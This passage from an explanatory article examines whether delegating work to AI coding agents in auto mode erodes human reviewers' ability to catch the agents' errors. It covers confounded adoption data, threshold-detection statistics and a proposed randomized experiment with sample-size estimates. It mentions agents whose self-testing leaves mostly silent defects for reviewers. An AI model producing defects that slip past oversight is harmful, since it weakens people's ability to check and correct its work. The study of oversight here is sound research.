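| Share of reviewers who are experienced | 20% | 90% |
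| Overall catch rate | 46% | 47% |

The loss does not appear in the overall figures. If new reviewers were the ones who delegated more, so that experienced people made up 80% of the low group and 10% of the high group, the overall rate would fall 41 points, from 64% to 23%, which is about twice the true loss.

Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This could be because they are interrupted less, or because the busiest developers are more likely to adopt auto mode. Similarly, Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic notes that some of the growth in auto-approve may come from users learning the product and adjusting it to fit preferences they already had.

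The work also changes. The Decoder attributes the growing length of Claude Code's runs to several causes, including more trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. More ambitious tasks could create a false threshold if subtle errors replaced obvious ones at some setting, much as an agent that tests its own work leaves reviewers with mostly silent defects. Public incidents are an even more selective sample, because errors that people catch in time rarely become incidents.

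Statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that somebody has recorded. Random assignment also balances the unrecorded ones, and a software company could use it without forcing anyone to delegate. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026 but initially left it optional for large organisations, so comparing those groups would also compare different kinds of customer. If a company instead changed the default for a random half of its accounts, the two halves would start out alike. Some users would override the default, which would make the effect of auto mode look smaller. For example, if 80% of the accounts with the new default used auto mode, compared with 25% of the others, a true 20-point loss of oversight from using it would appear as an 11-point loss (20 × 0.55). Researchers could correct for this if the default affected oversight only by changing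 which mode people used.

### Comparing a break with a smooth curve

Statisticians look for breaks by fitting models that contain one. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, describe software that fits several kinds. In simplified form, with x for the delegation level and e for the location of the break, two of them are

jump: catch rate = a + b × (1 if x > e, otherwise 0)

kink: catch rate = a + cx + b × (x − e if x > e, otherwise 0)

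The software can try many possible locations for e, fit the model at each, and keep the best fit. This search makes an ordinary significance test too likely to find a break where none exists. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real risk is lower because neighbouring locations share most of their data, and the software uses simulations to allow for this.

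Tests for a threshold often compare a kinked line with a straight one. Even if the test is done correctly, a better fit for the kinked line doesn't show that there is a kink, because a gentle curve might fit equally well. As an example, Fong and colleagues examined how the risk of passing on HIV varied with a measure of antibodies in 236 mothers with the virus. A model with a kink and a smooth curve both suggested that the relationship was not a straight line. The kinked model was easier to interpret, but that's not evidence that the body has a threshold. Fong and colleagues describe deciding whether a jump occurs as "especially challenging".

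A common way to choose between models is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility. The model with the lowest value wins:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + penalty

The log-likelihood is higher when the model fits better, and the penalty is normally 2 for each quantity that researchers estimate from the data. In *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025) show that the location of a kink also adds 2, but that the location of a jump should add 6, because a movable jump fits noise more easily. Two sloping lines that meet at a kink have a total penalty of 8, and two with a jump between them have 14, so the model with the jump is preferred only if its log-likelihood is more than 3 higher. When they applied their method to British COVID-19 case numbers, the results suggested that some of the jumps in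 an earlier analysis might not exist.

Their theory assumes that researchers have data arbitrarily close to the break. A handful of delegation levels can't supply that. Suppose the true catch rate either jumps from 80% to 30% at 35 minutes or follows this smooth curve:

catch rate = 0.30 + 0.50/(1 + e^(x − 35))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and x is in minutes. At 30 minutes, the jump gives 80% and the curve 79.7%. At 40 minutes, they give 30% and 30.3%. No realistic study could detect a difference of 0.3 points. At 34 minutes, the jump still gives 80% but the curve gives about 67%, so a study could distinguish them by measuring there. Distinguishing a steeper curve from the jump would require measurements even closer to 35 minutes.

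The result also depends on which smooth curve the threshold model is compared with. In a simulation with three true breaks, *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) found that models with breaks easily outperformed polynomials with up to one cubic term. But such polynomials fit a steep drop between two flat stretches poorly, so an S-shaped curve would be a stricter comparison for oversight data. The same paper advises against treating a tiny stretch with very few data points as a real segment, and nearly every segment in a study with five levels would be that small.

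Failing to find a threshold is weak evidence that there isn't one. Rural 21 reports that the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses of how ecosystems respond to environmental pressure and found statistical evidence of them in only three. Hillebrand said that thresholds might be absent or that the method might be unable to detect them. In simulated data, the method could distinguish the presence of a threshold from its absence when there was little noise. Other researchers replied in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021) that the results were consistent with many ecosystems having thresholds.

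### An experiment that could tell them apart

A decisive experiment would vary delegation in small increments on both sides of the point where an agent starts to act. Researchers could simulate the online shop and have a scripted agent carry out the clean-up job in 30 steps, changing the database at step 20. They would randomly assign participants to check the work after 10, 15, 19, 21, 25 or 30 steps. Everyone would get the same tasks and planted errors, all introduced by step 10 so that every check could reveal them. Review time would grow with the number of steps, so that a fall in the catch rate wouldn't simply reflect less time per step. The script would keep the quality of the AI constant.

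| Part of the catch rate | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Looking | Whether the participant opens the lines that contain the error |
| Seeing | Whether they mark it as an error, and how long that takes |
| Acting in time | Whether their correction takes effect before the simulated customers are harmed |

Participants would also review sound changes that look suspicious, because someone who marks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

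If nobody could undo the database change, people would lose the chance to act between steps 19 and 21. A random half of the participants should therefore be able to restore a backup before any customer is affected. If the catch rate dropped between those steps only for people without a backup, the cause would be irreversibility. If it dropped for both groups, people would probably be looking less or seeing less once the agent had acted, and the separate measures would show which.

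The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many independent observations at each delegation level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

For 40% and 30%, that is 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or about 350 observations per level. Six levels would need about 2,100, and comparing them separately with and without a backup would double that. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take almost 1,500 per level. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded 71 attempts at silent defects, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers would be enough for three levels at about 350 each.

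Results for several errors reviewed by the same participant aren't fully independent, because a careful person tends to catch more of them. If each participant encountered six errors, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the six would count as about three independent observations (6/(1 + 5 × 0.2)). Each level would then need about 118 people instead of 350.

Realistic error rates would add much more to the time needed. If 5% of jobs contained an error and each review took 15 minutes, a participant would review jobs for an average of five hours to see one error, and 2,100 observations would take more than 10,000 hours. Planting errors in half of the jobs would cut that to about 1,050 hours but would probably make people more alert than they are at work. A sensible compromise would be to start with frequent errors, find where the catch rate falls fastest, and then test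 extra levels in that range with rarer errors. If the steepest fall came between 10 and 15 steps, the second round would use 11, 12, 13 and 14.

Testing for a tipping point would take months, since habits and skills need time to change. Some participants would stay at a low level of delegation, while others would start there, spend several months at a high level, and then return. Researchers would compare the two groups after the return, using new errors of similar difficulty. Without the group that never changed, they couldn't distinguish a lasting loss from the effects of boredom or practice with the tests. To detect the difference between catching 60% of errors and catching 50%, they would need about 385 independent observations in each group. They would also have to repeat the comparison over the following months, because a gap that closed by itself would only mean that people were slow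 to readjust.
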